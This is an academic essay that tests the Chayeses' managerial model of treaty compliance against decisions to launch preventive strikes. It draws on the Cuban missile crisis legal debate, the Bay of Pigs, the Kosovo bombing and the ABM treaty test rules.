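# The managerial model of treaty compliance and decisions to use military force

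## What the model claims and what a preventive strike is

The managerial model of treaty compliance is a theory in international law and international relations about why states break treaties and how other states can get them to comply. According to the model, most breaches are unintended, and openness, assistance and discussion correct them better than punishment does. Two American lawyers, Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, developed it in the early 1990s, using the record of treaties on arms control, trade, labor and the environment.

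A preventive strike is an attack meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability, typically a nuclear weapon, that the rival might use later. A government that orders one knows that the UN Charter, itself a treaty, forbids states to use force against one another. Preventive strikes are therefore a difficult case for the managerial model, which traces most treaty breaches to causes other than choice and was not designed with such attacks in mind. If parts of the model apply to these strikes, they do so under much harder conditions than those it was designed for.

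### The managerial model in outline

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) sets out the argument as the opening chapter of a larger study. Abram Chayes was a Harvard Law School professor who had been Legal Adviser, the State Department's senior lawyer. Antonia Chayes was a former Under Secretary of the Air Force who had become a consultant on settling disputes. The full study, *The New Sovereignty* (Chayes and Chayes, 1995), has three chapters on sanctions and a longer second part on how to manage compliance without them.

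Chayes and Chayes argued against the enforcement model, which holds that states keep demanding treaties only if breaking them would do the state more harm than good. On that view, the way to improve compliance is to increase the penalties for breach, which in practice means military or economic sanctions. Chayes and Chayes objected that governments rarely use sanctions because they are expensive, hard to organize and of doubtful effect. They added that scholars who concentrate on sanctions overlook the ordinary diplomatic and institutional work that does most to keep treaties going. They presumed that states tend to comply, and defended this as a useful working assumption that nobody could prove or disprove by counting.

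Chayes and Chayes held that states tend to comply with treaties and that breaches often have three causes: treaty language that does not settle the disputed case, governments that lack the money or expertise to do what they promised, and the years that large social and economic changes take. Better procedures for settling disputes deal with unclear language, and technical and financial help deals with lack of capacity. Transparency, meaning the availability of reliable information about what the parties are doing, deals with slow change by making it likelier that national policies move toward the agreed standard over time.

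Chayes and Chayes combined the remedies in a process they called jawboning, sustained pressure on a state to explain, defend and change suspect conduct. Other governments examine the state's excuses one by one. If they reject them all, the state must either comply or openly defy the rule, and Chayes and Chayes thought even powerful states find this position very uncomfortable.

The managerial model plays down formal enforcement, and to a degree informal coercion, "except in egregious cases". An unprovoked attack on another state would surely count as egregious. The model therefore leaves room for coercion in response to the conduct that matters most here, but the article offers much less guidance on how coercion should work once a state resorts to it.

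The book discusses sanctions at greater length, mostly to argue against relying on them. Treaties seldom grant the power to impose sanctions, governments seldom use that power when they have it, and sanctions are unlikely to work when they do. A great power usually has to take the lead, so sanctions fall on some offenders and miss others, which damages their legitimacy. *The New Sovereignty* rejects the usual search for treaties with "teeth", whether military or economic, as misconceived. The UN Charter is relevant here because it allows the Security Council to authorize force against a state that threatens the peace. Such force is a response to another state's misconduct, whereas a preventive strike may itself be the breach.

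### What the model covers, and what it concedes

Chayes and Chayes considered only agreements of fairly high political importance, in fields such as security, economics and the environment, where a treaty is central to a wider system of regulation. Most of these agreements have many parties. The main exception is nuclear arms control, where the United States and the Soviet Union dealt with each other directly.

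It is debatable whether the Charter's ban on force belongs on this list. The ban is a security rule in a treaty with nearly universal membership, and the model does cover some agreements that amount to little more than general principles. But the model mainly concerns treaties that manage a problem over decades through reports, meetings and revised targets, and the ban on force involves few such procedures. A failure to account for preventive strikes would therefore show a limit of the model without undermining its account of ozone or trade agreements.

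"On Compliance" accepts that states sometimes break treaties on purpose. It allows that a government may do so when circumstances have changed considerably since the original bargain, and that some governments sign human rights treaties to please an audience, with little intention of keeping them. But it claims that a violation is "only infrequently" a willful flouting of legal obligation. It bases this claim on what it calls a passing familiarity with foreign affairs, and on a survey by the political scientist Robert Keohane, who examined two hundred years of American foreign relations and found only forty theoretically interesting cases in which an inconvenient commitment raised a serious question of whether to comply.

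That is thin support, because Keohane surveyed one country and chose cases for their theoretical interest, so his survey cannot give a rate of deliberate breach for states in general. A larger problem is that frequency is a poor guide to importance. To show that nobody can measure the general level of compliance, Chayes and Chayes asked how a statistician should weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. Their example also shows that the rarity of deliberate breaches is little reassurance, since a single breach can be a war.

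The same problem affects another of their claims, that a treaty needs only an acceptable level of compliance overall. They compared this to speed limits on interstate highways, where most American communities tolerate average speeds about ten miles an hour above the limit and the system works well enough. They expected parties to be stricter about security treaties because the stakes are higher, but they found that governments had tolerated some departures from those too. The comparison fits the ban on force badly, because a state that bombs a neighbor after thirty years of peace would still have a high average level of compliance.

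Compliance also differs from effectiveness. Compliance is conduct that matches what a rule requires, whether or not the rule caused it or solved the problem behind it. Chayes and Chayes noted that members of the international whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population collapsed because the quotas were too high. They still thought compliance was a fair first approximation of effectiveness, since states usually write treaties to improve the situation at hand.

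A government may comply with the ban on force while a rival builds the weapon it fears, or it may break the ban with a preventive strike and destroy the rival's reactor. Most states have no wish to attack anyone on a given day, so their restraint counts as compliance but isn't evidence that the law restrained them. That evidence has to come from cases in which a government seriously considered an attack.

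### The prohibition on force and its exceptions

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. The Charter allows two exceptions. Article 51 preserves the inherent right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", and the Security Council may authorize force against a threat to the peace. With the Council's authorization, a state may lawfully attack even to prevent a distant danger, which *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* (Deeks, 2015) treats as uncontroversial. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, Abram Chayes became a leading advocate of the strict view that the United States and its allies, once they had brought the matter to the Council, could not strike Iraq without its explicit authorization.

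The hard legal question is what a state may do alone before anyone has attacked it. The traditional test comes from the diplomatic exchange that followed British forces' destruction of the *Caroline*, an American steamer, in 1837. It requires a need for self-defense that is "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

Deeks sorts claims of self-defense by how near and how certain the expected attack is. Anticipatory self-defense, in her usage, meets the *Caroline* test, as when the enemy is about to launch its missiles. Pre-emptive self-defense is action against a particular, tangible course of action that the state expects to turn into an attack shortly. Both fit the broader common meaning of a pre-emptive strike, an attack meant to forestall an enemy attack that seems about to happen. Preventive self-defense responds to a serious but more distant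 threat. The state cannot tell when or where an attack might come, and it may lack credible evidence that the other side has both the means and the intention to attack.

Scholars and governments disagree about how early a state may use force in self-defense. Some scholars read Article 51 literally and require an actual armed attack first, but Deeks finds that this is now a minority view. Many governments and scholars accept force against an imminent attack. The usual example is Israel's strike on the Egyptian air force in 1967, after Egypt had massed troops on the border and closed the Straits of Tiran. Some defend acting a little earlier. Few hold that a state may strike preventively on its own authority. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, other governments widely condemned the strike, in part because they did not believe that Iraq's nuclear program yet posed a tangible threat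 of force.

State practice does not fit this ranking neatly. In its 2002 National Security Strategy, the US government claimed a right to act against weapons of mass destruction "even if uncertainty remains" about the time and place of the enemy's attack, and it presented this as long-standing law. In 2007 Israel bombed a nearly finished reactor at al Kibar in Syria, which was still some way from producing material for a weapon, and hardly any government protested. Deeks notes that Syria had built its reactor in secret, probably with North Korean help, whereas Iraq, whose reactor Israel bombed in 1981, had built openly and let in inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. She doubts that these facts explain the whole change in reaction and suggests that states may have become more willing to accept early action against such weapons, though she acknowledges that one case cannot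 establish this.

### A decision somebody makes

Much of the noncompliance that the managerial model explains happens without anyone deciding to break a rule. A government that promises to cut sulfur dioxide emissions by 30 percent has to build a system to regulate power companies and drivers, and it can miss the target while trying to meet it. A preventive strike, by contrast, requires a decision: a head of government consults a small circle of ministers, commanders and intelligence officials, then orders forces to carry it out.

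The decision whether to strike is too important to be handled as ministry routine, where, according to the model, states normally follow the rule. Chayes and Chayes conceded that states may know they can violate their commitments "in a crunch", even though they do not negotiate treaties with routine violation in mind, and a possible strike is almost by definition a crunch. Legal advice is usually available too. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, State Department lawyers argued that Soviet missiles in Cuba did not amount to an armed attack under Article 51. A government that goes ahead can therefore seldom claim that it did not know the rule.

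The managerial process also cannot undo a preventive strike. The Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in breach of its 1972 treaty with the United States on missile defenses, and agreed to remove it after years of argument. Patient pressure could work in that case because the radar could still be removed. After aircraft have bombed a reactor, other states can argue about blame and about the next strike, but they cannot reverse the deaths the attack caused.

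A deliberate strike is not always a deliberate breach, which is a violation chosen by a government that knows the rule and could have kept it. The attacker may sincerely believe that Article 51 covers its case, and where lawyers disagree about how early a state may act, outsiders will find it hard to tell sincere belief from pretext. But the *Caroline* test excuses early force because the defender had no moment to deliberate. A preventive strike normally follows long deliberation, and the more carefully a government has weighed its options, the weaker its claim looks under this traditional standard.

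Two sets of obligations usually apply. The prohibition on force binds the state that considers striking, and a treaty may bar its target from building the weapon in question. Perez (1996), in *Who Killed Sovereignty?*, a review of the Chayeses' book by a former State Department lawyer, discussed a related problem, North Korea's attempt to acquire nuclear weapons. The Chayeses had stressed the progress that other states were making in drawing a stubborn government into the rules. Two political scientists whose book Perez reviewed alongside theirs stressed the right of states to protect themselves by denying North Korea the weapons. Perez concluded that a proper description of the case required both the managerial vocabulary and the older legal one of performance and breach. He was writing about the state that wanted the weapon, but a government deciding whether to bomb such a state can describe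 the case in the same two ways, and they favor different policies.

The managerial model would partly explain a decision to strike if unclear law, or another of the causes it gives for noncompliance, played a real part in the decision, or if its presumption of compliance helped explain why some governments considered an attack and held back. For the model's tools to restrain such a decision, information, consultation and the demand for reasons would have to reach a small group of people before they gave the order, and change what they ordered.

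The same tools might reduce the occasions for a strike by changing how the target behaves or is perceived, even if they don't restrain the attacker. Inspectors who can show that a reactor is not feeding a weapons program may remove the reason for bombing it. But they may also find that it is, which would give a hesitant government evidence to justify a strike.

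## The presumption that states comply, and the Cuban missile crisis

Chayes and Chayes gave three reasons for presuming that states tend to keep their treaties: governments save effort by following rules they have already accepted, treaties reflect the interests of the states that negotiate them, and officials feel bound by law. All three are plausible for routine government decisions, but a decision to attack another state is far from routine. Their article's main example of such a decision is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when Abram Chayes was the State Department's Legal Adviser.

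### An assumption chosen for its usefulness

The American international lawyer Louis Henkin wrote that almost all nations observe almost all of their legal obligations almost all of the time. Scholars often repeat the remark, but Chayes and Chayes knew of nobody who had supplied evidence for it. They traced the opposite claim, that states comply only out of interest, to Machiavelli and thought it was just as hard to test. A skeptic can always find some interest that a state served by keeping a treaty, so the claim risks being true by definition.

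Since neither claim can be proved, Chayes and Chayes proposed choosing the one more helpful for the inquiry at hand. A game theorist studying the abstract structure of relations between states may find it useful to assume that each state calculates its advantage. In their view, someone who wants to improve compliance learns more by presuming that states are inclined to comply, as most practitioners do.

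They wrote that the three reasons, singly or together, need not produce compliance "in every case or even in any particular instance". One war therefore cannot refute the presumption, and nobody can use it to predict whether a particular government will attack. By their own standard, the presumption is worth applying to decisions to use force only if it helps to explain those decisions. That depends on whether the three reasons still operate when a government is considering an attack.

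### The three reasons under pressure

The argument from efficiency is that decisions take money and officials' time, so a sensible government doesn't reassess the advantages and disadvantages of every obligation unless it has convincing evidence that circumstances have changed. Scholars of organizations reach the same conclusion because bureaucracies work through routines, and a treaty, once adopted, becomes one of the rules that officials routinely follow. Officials who dislike the treaty usually argue about what it means, and anyone who proposes an outright violation "bears a heavy burden of persuasion".

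A government that is considering an attack usually has evidence that circumstances have changed, such as photographs of missile sites, and a week of senior officials' time is trivial compared with a possible war. In 1962 President Kennedy set regular procedure aside and took advice from a special committee of the National Security Council, known as ExComm. Routine legal work still had some effect, because government lawyers had examined the legality of action against Cuba several weeks earlier. *Towards 'world support' and 'the ultimate judgment of history'* (Colman 2019), a study of the American legal case based on declassified files, shows that the lawyers had a nearly finished argument when the crisis began.

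The argument from interests is that international law binds states only by their consent, so no state has to sign a treaty that harms it. Negotiation brings a treaty closer to the parties' interests. Agencies inside each government bargain over the national position, then governments bargain with one another, often for years, and some revise their view of their own interests along the way. Chayes and Chayes inferred that where breaches are endemic, the original bargain probably failed to reflect the parties' interests. They accepted that a state's incentives may look different when it has to comply, but argued that the commitment itself changes those incentives, since other states now expect the government to keep it.

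Most states have good reason to want a general ban on force, because they don't want to be attacked. But a government can want to keep the ban and still want an exception for a missile base or reactor it fears. Stradner's law dissertation, *The Kosovo War in the Shadow of International Law and Power* (2016), uses game theory to explain why the general interest may not prevail. In a repeated game, a state obeys a rule it could gain from breaking only while the benefits of later cooperation, which it would lose, outweigh the immediate gain. Stradner argues that when the stakes are as high as they are in war, cooperation is unlikely even if the game never ends.

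Stradner examines NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, which the Security Council had not authorized. When Robin Cook, the British foreign secretary, told Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, that he had problems with his lawyers over the plan, she replied, "Get new lawyers." Stradner concludes that law had no intrinsic importance in the decision. The exchange supports that conclusion for Albright, but it also shows that Cook took his lawyers' objection seriously enough to raise it with an ally, though the objection did not stop the bombing.

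The argument from norms is that officials, like other people, generally accept that they ought to obey the law. Chayes and Chayes illustrated it with the 1972 treaty on missile defenses. Without the treaty, a Soviet missile defense system would have led the United States to make a suitable military or political response, but the same system built in breach of the treaty would have provoked hostility across the whole relationship. They found their strongest evidence, which they called circumstantial, in the care governments take in drafting treaties, since governments would hardly take such care if they expected nobody to feel bound.

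A sense of obligation could survive a crisis better than bureaucratic routine, since even a handful of people can feel bound by a rule. The missile defense example doesn't establish that they do, because it describes how other states react to a breach, and a government with no sense of duty could also take that reaction into account. Better evidence would come from what officials said and did in private when the law prohibited something they wanted to do.

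The Kennedy administration had provided a discouraging example in 1961, when it sponsored a landing by Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. *The National Security Lawyer, In Crisis* (Bauer 2018), a study by a former White House Counsel, draws on the unpublished memoir of Leonard Meeker, Chayes's deputy. Meeker warned that the invasion was "in clear violation of international law". Secretary of State Dean Rusk asked him to stop raising the matter in memos to the President, and Walt Rostow, the deputy national security adviser, told him to go back to the State Department and tend to his legal business.

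### How much breach a rule can bear

Chayes and Chayes used their comparison with speed limits to ask how much noncompliance a treaty can withstand before it stops working. They suggested that the acceptable level depends on how heavily the parties rely on one another to comply and what they lose if others don't. When security is at stake, that level can be very low. In the 1970s, for example, the United States pressured South Korea and Taiwan into dropping plans for nuclear fuel reprocessing plants, which can produce material for weapons.

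The parties to a treaty settle the acceptable level of compliance through politics, because no outside standard fixes it. Much the same interests are in play as when they wrote the rule. An economist would advise governments to spend more on enforcement until the extra compliance is worth only what it costs, but nobody can measure these quantities.

Chayes and Chayes also thought that scholars exaggerate the danger of a treaty unraveling once some parties cheat, because states that still benefit on balance have reason to keep complying. They did suspect that treaties have a tipping point, and might collapse if enough parties defect or a major power commits an especially serious breach. They used this idea to explain why governments react so differently to different offenses. When parties to the treaty on endangered species banned the ivory trade in 1989, Japan had a legal right to opt out,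 but doing so would have left little of the ban. The United States and several European governments pressed Japan until it joined. The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk plainly breached a security treaty, but the United States protested and kept the treaty in force because the radar did not threaten the basic bargain.

An acceptable average level of compliance does little to reassure a state that needs to know whether its neighbor is about to attack. The idea of a tipping point is more useful for the ban on force because it draws attention to what a particular attack would encourage other states to do. That depends largely on the attacker's justification, which other governments can reuse. The State Department's lawyers worried about this in 1962. In an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, a television history, Abram Chayes recalled the difficulty of calling the missiles in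 Cuba an armed attack on the United States. The Soviet Union could have said the same about American missiles in Turkey and Italy.

### The legal argument of October 1962

In the late summer of 1962, as Soviet arms reached Cuba, some members of Congress called for a naval blockade. Colman found the discouraging assessment that Chayes wrote that September, before anyone had discovered nuclear missiles there. A wartime blockade allows a navy to stop the ships of third countries, but the United States was not at war with Cuba. A "pacific blockade", imposed in peacetime to coerce a country, traditionally affected only that country's own ships, and it would have to be proportionate to a specific wrong by Cuba. The Organization of American States (OAS), the regional body of the Americas, could back a blockade by a two-thirds vote. But the blockade might then count as "enforcement action", which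 Article 53 of the UN Charter allows a regional body to take only with authorization from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

On 16 October Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing missiles that could reach the United States. ExComm soon concentrated on two options: a blockade and an air strike that might lead to an invasion. On 18 October Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, advised that the Soviets had a curious respect for legal form and that a legally established blockade would do much to deter them. The same day, while Chayes was abroad, Rusk asked Meeker for an analysis of American rights under international law.

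The lawyers argued the matter before ExComm on 19 October, in a session that Chayes later compared to a moot court. Nicholas Katzenbach, the Deputy Attorney General, said that self-defense was enough justification. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state advising Kennedy, thought that a country facing such a threat needed no legal justification. Meeker held that the missiles were not an armed attack, so the United States could not rely on self-defense under the Charter. He proposed using the Rio Pact, a 1947 treaty among the American states that allows them to respond, with force if necessary, to a situation that endangers the peace of the Americas.

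Under Article 53, this plan would still need the Security Council's authorization if it counted as enforcement action. Meeker argued that it did not, because only binding measures count as enforcement action and the OAS would merely recommend the use of force, leaving each member free to refuse. He cited a dispute over the OAS's 1960 measures against the Dominican Republic, in which the Soviet Union failed to persuade the Council that the measures were enforcement action, and a 1962 advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice.

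Chayes later defended this argument but conceded that it read Article 53 "drastically" narrowly, in the first case of a regional organization using force. The argument also removed the obstacle he had identified in September. A critic could fairly say that the lawyers found a way around the veto because the government now needed one, but the argument they chose still did not allow the United States to act alone.

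Officials also considered whether a blockade required a declaration of war. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (1962) noted considerable authority for the view that a blockade presupposes a state of war. Rusk saw legal advantages in a declaration, but Kennedy opposed one because he thought it would increase the pressure to attack the missile sites. Officials therefore called the operation a quarantine and limited it to offensive weapons. Kennedy announced it on 22 October, and the OAS endorsed it unanimously the next day. By 28 October the Soviet Union had agreed to remove the missiles.

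In the WGBH interview, Chayes explained how the legal advice might have affected the choice between an air strike, an invasion and a blockade. His office advised that the United States had to go to the OAS before it used any force. Neither an air strike nor an invasion could be a surprise if some twenty other governments knew about it in advance. In his view the advice was therefore "tantamount to saying" that a blockade was the only available option, at least at first. The requirement to go to the OAS first ruled out a surprise attack, even though nothing in Meeker's argument forbade the OAS to approve an air strike.

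### What Chayes claimed for law

Chayes gave his full account in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a short 1974 book that "wears its autobiography lightly", according to Opinio Juris' *Remembering Abe Chayes on the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012). He describes law as constraining the decision, helping to justify it, and providing organizations and procedures through which governments could act. Bauer quotes and examines each of these claims in detail.

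Chayes wrote that law, as a constraint, affected the decision "substantively, but not decisively, and not directly". Legal considerations reached Kennedy's advisers mixed with moral and diplomatic ones, and each adviser took from the legal debate what suited his own purposes. Chayes also thought that degree matters even when a government breaks the law. Years before the joint article, he distinguished a driver who exceeds a 60-mile speed limit by five miles an hour from one who exceeds it by much more. This version of the speed-limit comparison suits decisions on force better than the one about average compliance. The quarantine may have been unlawful and still have been a much smaller departure from the Charter than bombing Cuba would have been.

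Chayes accepted that a government may already have decided to act when its lawyers write the legal justification. He still thought the work worthwhile because the need for a respectable argument imposes some discipline. He cited the Declaration of Independence as a successful justification written after the fact. In his view, relying only on self-defense, as the United States would have construed it, would have signaled that the country did not take law very seriously.

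Third, Chayes claimed that the OAS gave the United States a recognized body to take the dispute to, and a formal resolution on which each member had to take a position. The vote was unanimous, and the result reached Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, while he was addressing the Security Council. Chayes believed that the vote impressed other governments far more than its legal weight alone would explain. Just Security's *International Law Was Key to Solving the Cold War's Greatest Crisis* similarly argues that organizations give governments a place to negotiate and act together in a crisis.

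Colman offers some independent evidence of how the legal justification worked abroad. Allied governments supported the United States out of political self-interest, and a NATO diplomat noted afterward that critics had heavily attacked the blockade's legal basis. But British files show that the legal position still mattered, because governments needed domestic backing for their support. Law had modest political value, less than Chayes claimed but more than Acheson allowed.

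### Acheson and the legal critics

Acheson argued publicly in 1963 that when a rival threatens the power, position and prestige of the United States, "the law simply does not deal with such questions of ultimate power". He also said that the survival of nations is not a matter of law. Rusk (1976), in *Reflections on War and Peace, Collective Security, and the Snapping Hounds of Hell*, granted that this remark had some truth but added that in a nuclear world "the survival of nations may depend upon law".

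Chayes's view was closer to Acheson's than their quarrel suggests. In the WGBH interview, he recalled that Abraham Lincoln had broken parts of the Constitution to save the rest, and he conceded that a government in an extreme crisis need not always consider itself bound by law. He insisted only that it should take the legal issues seriously first. This position would not, in principle, rule out a preventive strike by a government that had first taken full legal advice.

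Other lawyers thought that the law did apply and that the United States had broken it. Quincy Wright argued in the *American Journal of International Law* in 1963 that only an actual armed attack would have justified the quarantine. Without one, if peaceful means failed, the United States could only go to the UN. He added that the OAS could not reduce the rights of the Soviet Union, which was not a member, and he likened the American action to Britain's seizure of the Suez Canal and the Soviet intervention in Hungary in 1956. The political scientist William Gerberding also found the legal case weak and dismissed it as "compensatory legalizing", but he thought its weakness mattered very little because he considered the quarantine a great success of American foreign policy.

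Colman reports that most American jurists who published a view within a year or two of the quarantine considered it lawful, while Chayes admitted that many scholars, perhaps most, disputed Meeker's theory. Chayes reconciled the two in his television interview by saying that most lawyers thought the quarantine legal but preferred to justify it as self-defense.

That preference has large consequences for preventive strikes. MacChesney (1963), in a comment printed with *The Soviet-Cuban Quarantine and Self-Defense*, defended the quarantine as self-defense and denied that it was preventive war, because the measures were moderate and meant to prevent a war. But moderation concerns how much force a state uses, and the reason for using force was still a capability that might be used later. Katzenbach and a co-author had gone further in a 1961 book, arguing that no state could be expected to wait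 for a nuclear attack before defending itself. A government could use that argument to justify an air strike as easily as a quarantine. Meeker's theory was weaker as a reading of the Charter, but it was much less useful to a state that wanted to bomb on its own authority.

### What the recordings add

Kennedy secretly recorded many of his meetings, and the tapes, along with memoirs and oral histories, became available after Chayes wrote his book. Bauer used them to ask which lawyers the administration consulted and when, how independent they were, and what it did with their advice.

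By the time Rusk called on Meeker, the President and his advisers had ruled out inaction and narrowed the options to an air strike and a blockade. Kennedy had made clear that he did not want a declaration of war. Bauer concludes that Meeker's job was to build a case for a blockade without such a declaration, and finds no evidence that anyone asked him whether the United States could lawfully use force at all. Meeker had about half a day to do the work. By contrast, when the Reagan administration wanted to develop missile defenses without breaking the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Defense Department had a standing legal unit to review each proposed test.

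The lawyers were not very independent either. In August 1962 Norbert Schlei of the Justice Department wrote a memorandum that relied on the Monroe Doctrine, the old American policy of keeping European powers out of the Western Hemisphere. When Schlei included the doctrine in a draft statement for President Kennedy, the president snapped, "What the hell is that?", and his aides rewrote the text. At the end of his part in the October legal discussion, Attorney General Robert Kennedy told Katzenbach, "Remember now, you're working for me." Meeker thought he was half joking.

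Robert Kennedy's views on the OAS show how hard the evidence is to interpret. In his memoir he wrote that the vote had changed the United States from an outlaw into a country acting lawfully with twenty allies. Meeker remembered him saying at the October session that the OAS question was "all political; it's not legal". Colman reports that Kennedy regarded OAS support as decisive and thought it made a declaration of war unnecessary. Bauer stresses how strongly Kennedy favored military action and doubts that he cared about the quarantine's legal standing. Kennedy may have thought the vote politically valuable but legally unnecessary, and described it in legal terms only afterward.

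The administration did make an effort to get the OAS vote. The State Department needed an extra day to approach Latin American leaders, while officials feared that the missiles might become operational or that the press might break the story. Chayes ran to the White House with the resolution so that the quarantine proclamation could cite it, and Kennedy signed the order allowing the navy to stop ships only after it arrived. On the day of the legal session, CIA director John McCone wrote that the government might have to assemble the OAS "for legal reasons". These are better signs of legal influence than later praise for the rule of law, because they date from the crisis and the delay was risky.

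The recordings do not show that Kennedy felt unable to act without the vote. Theodore Sorensen, his adviser and speechwriter, wrote that Kennedy would have gone ahead anyway, and the State Department told its diplomats to use whatever pressure would get prompt support. Legal advice probably affected the timing and form of the quarantine and helped officials who already preferred it to an air strike. The recordings give little reason to think that legal advice could have stopped a president who had decided to bomb.

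### How much one case can prove

Chayes himself called the decision over-determined, meaning that several causes pushed toward the milder option. He described one of them, the fear that even a few Soviet missiles might hit the United States, as a very strong restraint on Kennedy. When a government has both prudential and legal reasons for a choice, the choice can't show how much the law contributed. A better test would be a case in which a government saw a clear military advantage in a strike, had little to fear from retaliation, and still held back after its lawyers objected.

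The Bay of Pigs is closer to such a test. The same administration ignored the same adviser, Meeker, though his warning in 1961 was if anything plainer than his advice in 1962. In 1961 he was objecting to a policy his superiors wanted, whereas in 1962 his advice supported an option that several of them already favored and that a legal justification would make easier to carry out. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that legal advice has more influence when it strengthens one side of an open argument than when it opposes a settled plan.

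Participants' memories are another problem. Chayes said that the legal offices of the three departments had largely agreed before the crisis, but Bauer found that they disagreed about self-defense. Chayes remembered Meeker working all night on the argument, whereas Meeker recalled delivering it at seven in the evening. These are small errors, but much of Chayes's case depends on a session he did not attend, and he had good reason to think well of his office's work.

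Bauer's most serious criticism is of Chayes's method, which treated the time officials spent on legal questions and the adjustments they made to their plans as signs that law had influenced them. Bauer observes that on this approach "law cannot lose", because almost any legal activity confirms its influence. The presumption of compliance has a similar weakness, since nothing a government does in a particular case could be evidence against it.

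### Later research on legal advice and force

Pearlstein (2019), in *Getting Past the Imperial Presidency*, argues that researchers count the wrong things when they list the occasions on which American presidents used force without authorization and conclude that law hardly matters. Lawyers often disagree about what a rule requires, decisions usually have several causes, and nobody has said what rate of compliance would show that a rule works. No law, including the law against murder, achieves perfect compliance. These points apply equally to anyone who cites a low rate of breach as proof that the ban on force works.

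Pearlstein proposes instead to study whether officials inside the government share a sense of legal obligation and follow accepted procedures for settling what the rules mean. She takes this test from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who located law in those two things. By this standard, the evidence from the missile crisis is mixed. ExComm held a serious legal debate before the final decision, but the participants had little sense of a common obligation. Acheson denied that the law applied, Katzenbach thought self-defense sufficient, and Meeker accepted the stricter rule and looked for a way to satisfy it.

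Pearlstein's approach is better than counting outcomes, but it answers a somewhat different question. She treats shared beliefs and accepted procedures as evidence in themselves that legal constraint exists. Whether lawyers can prevent a strike also depends on whether those procedures ever change the order. Comparing several decisions would help, and Teratani (2025) has begun to do so in *Postwar American Diplomacy and International Law*, which examines how legal advisers understood international law in the Cuban crisis, the Dominican crisis and the Vietnam War.

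Given this record, Bauer doubts that lawyers in a security crisis can always identify a single best view of the law, or that a president must defer to it when other reasonable readings exist. He would let them, led by a senior lawyer such as the White House Counsel, offer any reading they can defend reasonably and in good faith. In return, the government would have to publish its legal position and an account of how it got its advice. Under this arrangement, a president could probably find a lawyer willing to defend many preventive strikes. Publication would restrain him only if he worried, before giving the order, about how the argument would look afterward.

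## Ambiguity, limited capacity and delay as causes of breach

If governments generally mean to keep their treaties, their apparent breaches need an explanation other than choice. Chayes and Chayes attributed them to unclear language, limited capacity and the slowness of social and economic change. All three are common in labor and environmental treaties, but it is much less clear that any of them could lead a government to order an attack.

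### Causes and defenses

Chayes and Chayes accepted that ambiguity, limited capacity and delay could be called causes of noncompliance, but thought it more useful to treat them as "defenses" in the lawyer's sense. A defense is a plea that excuses, justifies or extenuates what looks like a breach. International courts seldom hear such pleas, but diplomats argue in much the same way. One government complains, another explains itself, and the other parties accept or reject the explanation. The plea must be consistent with the duty to perform treaties in good faith. If it succeeds, the conduct is not, strictly speaking, a violation.

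A cause of a breach must operate before the act, but a defense only has to be available afterward. If a government misses an emissions target because it has too few engineers to inspect its power stations, the shortage is both the cause of the breach and a defense for it. If a government bombs a reactor for strategic reasons and then cites unsettled law on self-defense, it may have a respectable defense, but the unsettled law did not cause the attack. Outsiders easily confuse causes with defenses because their evidence for either is often what the government said to justify itself.

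Treating the causes as defenses can also make willful breaches seem rarer than they are. Every accepted plea removes an incident from the list of violations, and governments may accept a weak plea because they like the result or want to avoid a quarrel. Silence can also keep an incident off the list. Hardly any government protested when Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007, but their silence is not evidence that Israel found the law unclear.

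### How unclear language leads to a breach

Treaty drafters cannot foresee every case. When they do foresee a difficult one, they may disagree about it and settle for wording that each party can read in its own way. Technology and politics also change after the parties sign. As a result, there is often a range of conduct that a party can reasonably call lawful, and usually no court has compulsory jurisdiction to decide the matter. A state acting in good faith may keep to its own reading and try to persuade the others.

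More detailed drafting only partly solves the problem of ambiguity. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibits nuclear tests everywhere except underground, has five articles on two or three pages. START, a later American-Soviet treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons, is the size of a telephone book. The United States wanted the extra detail because it left less room for argument. But Chayes and Chayes pointed out that a list of prohibited items suggests that everything else is allowed, and that rules may become so complex that only a few experts can understand or manipulate them. General language can work well if the parties trust those who apply it. The North Atlantic Treaty, for example, is worded very generally and has lasted.

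Governments sometimes exploit unclear treaty language. GATT, the world trade agreement of the time, prohibited import quotas. When American steelmakers demanded protection from Japanese competition, the Nixon administration's trade lawyers devised an arrangement in which Japanese producers "volunteered" to limit their sales. Under SALT I, a 1972 agreement limiting nuclear missiles, the United States promised not to conceal its missiles deliberately from Soviet satellites and other remote sensors. It then put opaque shelters over its missile silos while it worked on them. Chayes and Chayes thought that both sides in the Cold War expected some probing of this kind, although it might ordinarily be inconsistent with good faith. They argued that governments frequently hold disputed interpretations sincerely, but conceded that sincerity and evasion are often both present in practice.

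### Missile defense and the secret test rules

The Reagan administration set up the Strategic Defense Initiative to develop a space-based missile defense system. Under the traditional reading, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 prohibited even testing "components" for such a system. The administration proposed a "broad interpretation" that would have allowed it to develop and test the whole system. Congress insisted that the program follow the traditional reading.

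The Defense Department set up a legal unit that checked each proposed test against intricate internal rules. The unit usually approved a device because its low power or some other design feature prevented it from working as a component. Some of the rules drew distinctions that had no basis in the treaty's text, such as the use of speed and angle of re-entry to separate long-range missile warheads from shorter-range ones.

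Chayes and Chayes believed that officials applied the rules conscientiously. But the US government kept the rules secret, no Soviet lawyer had approved them, and outsiders could not necessarily observe the features that made a test acceptable. The United States would probably not have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms.

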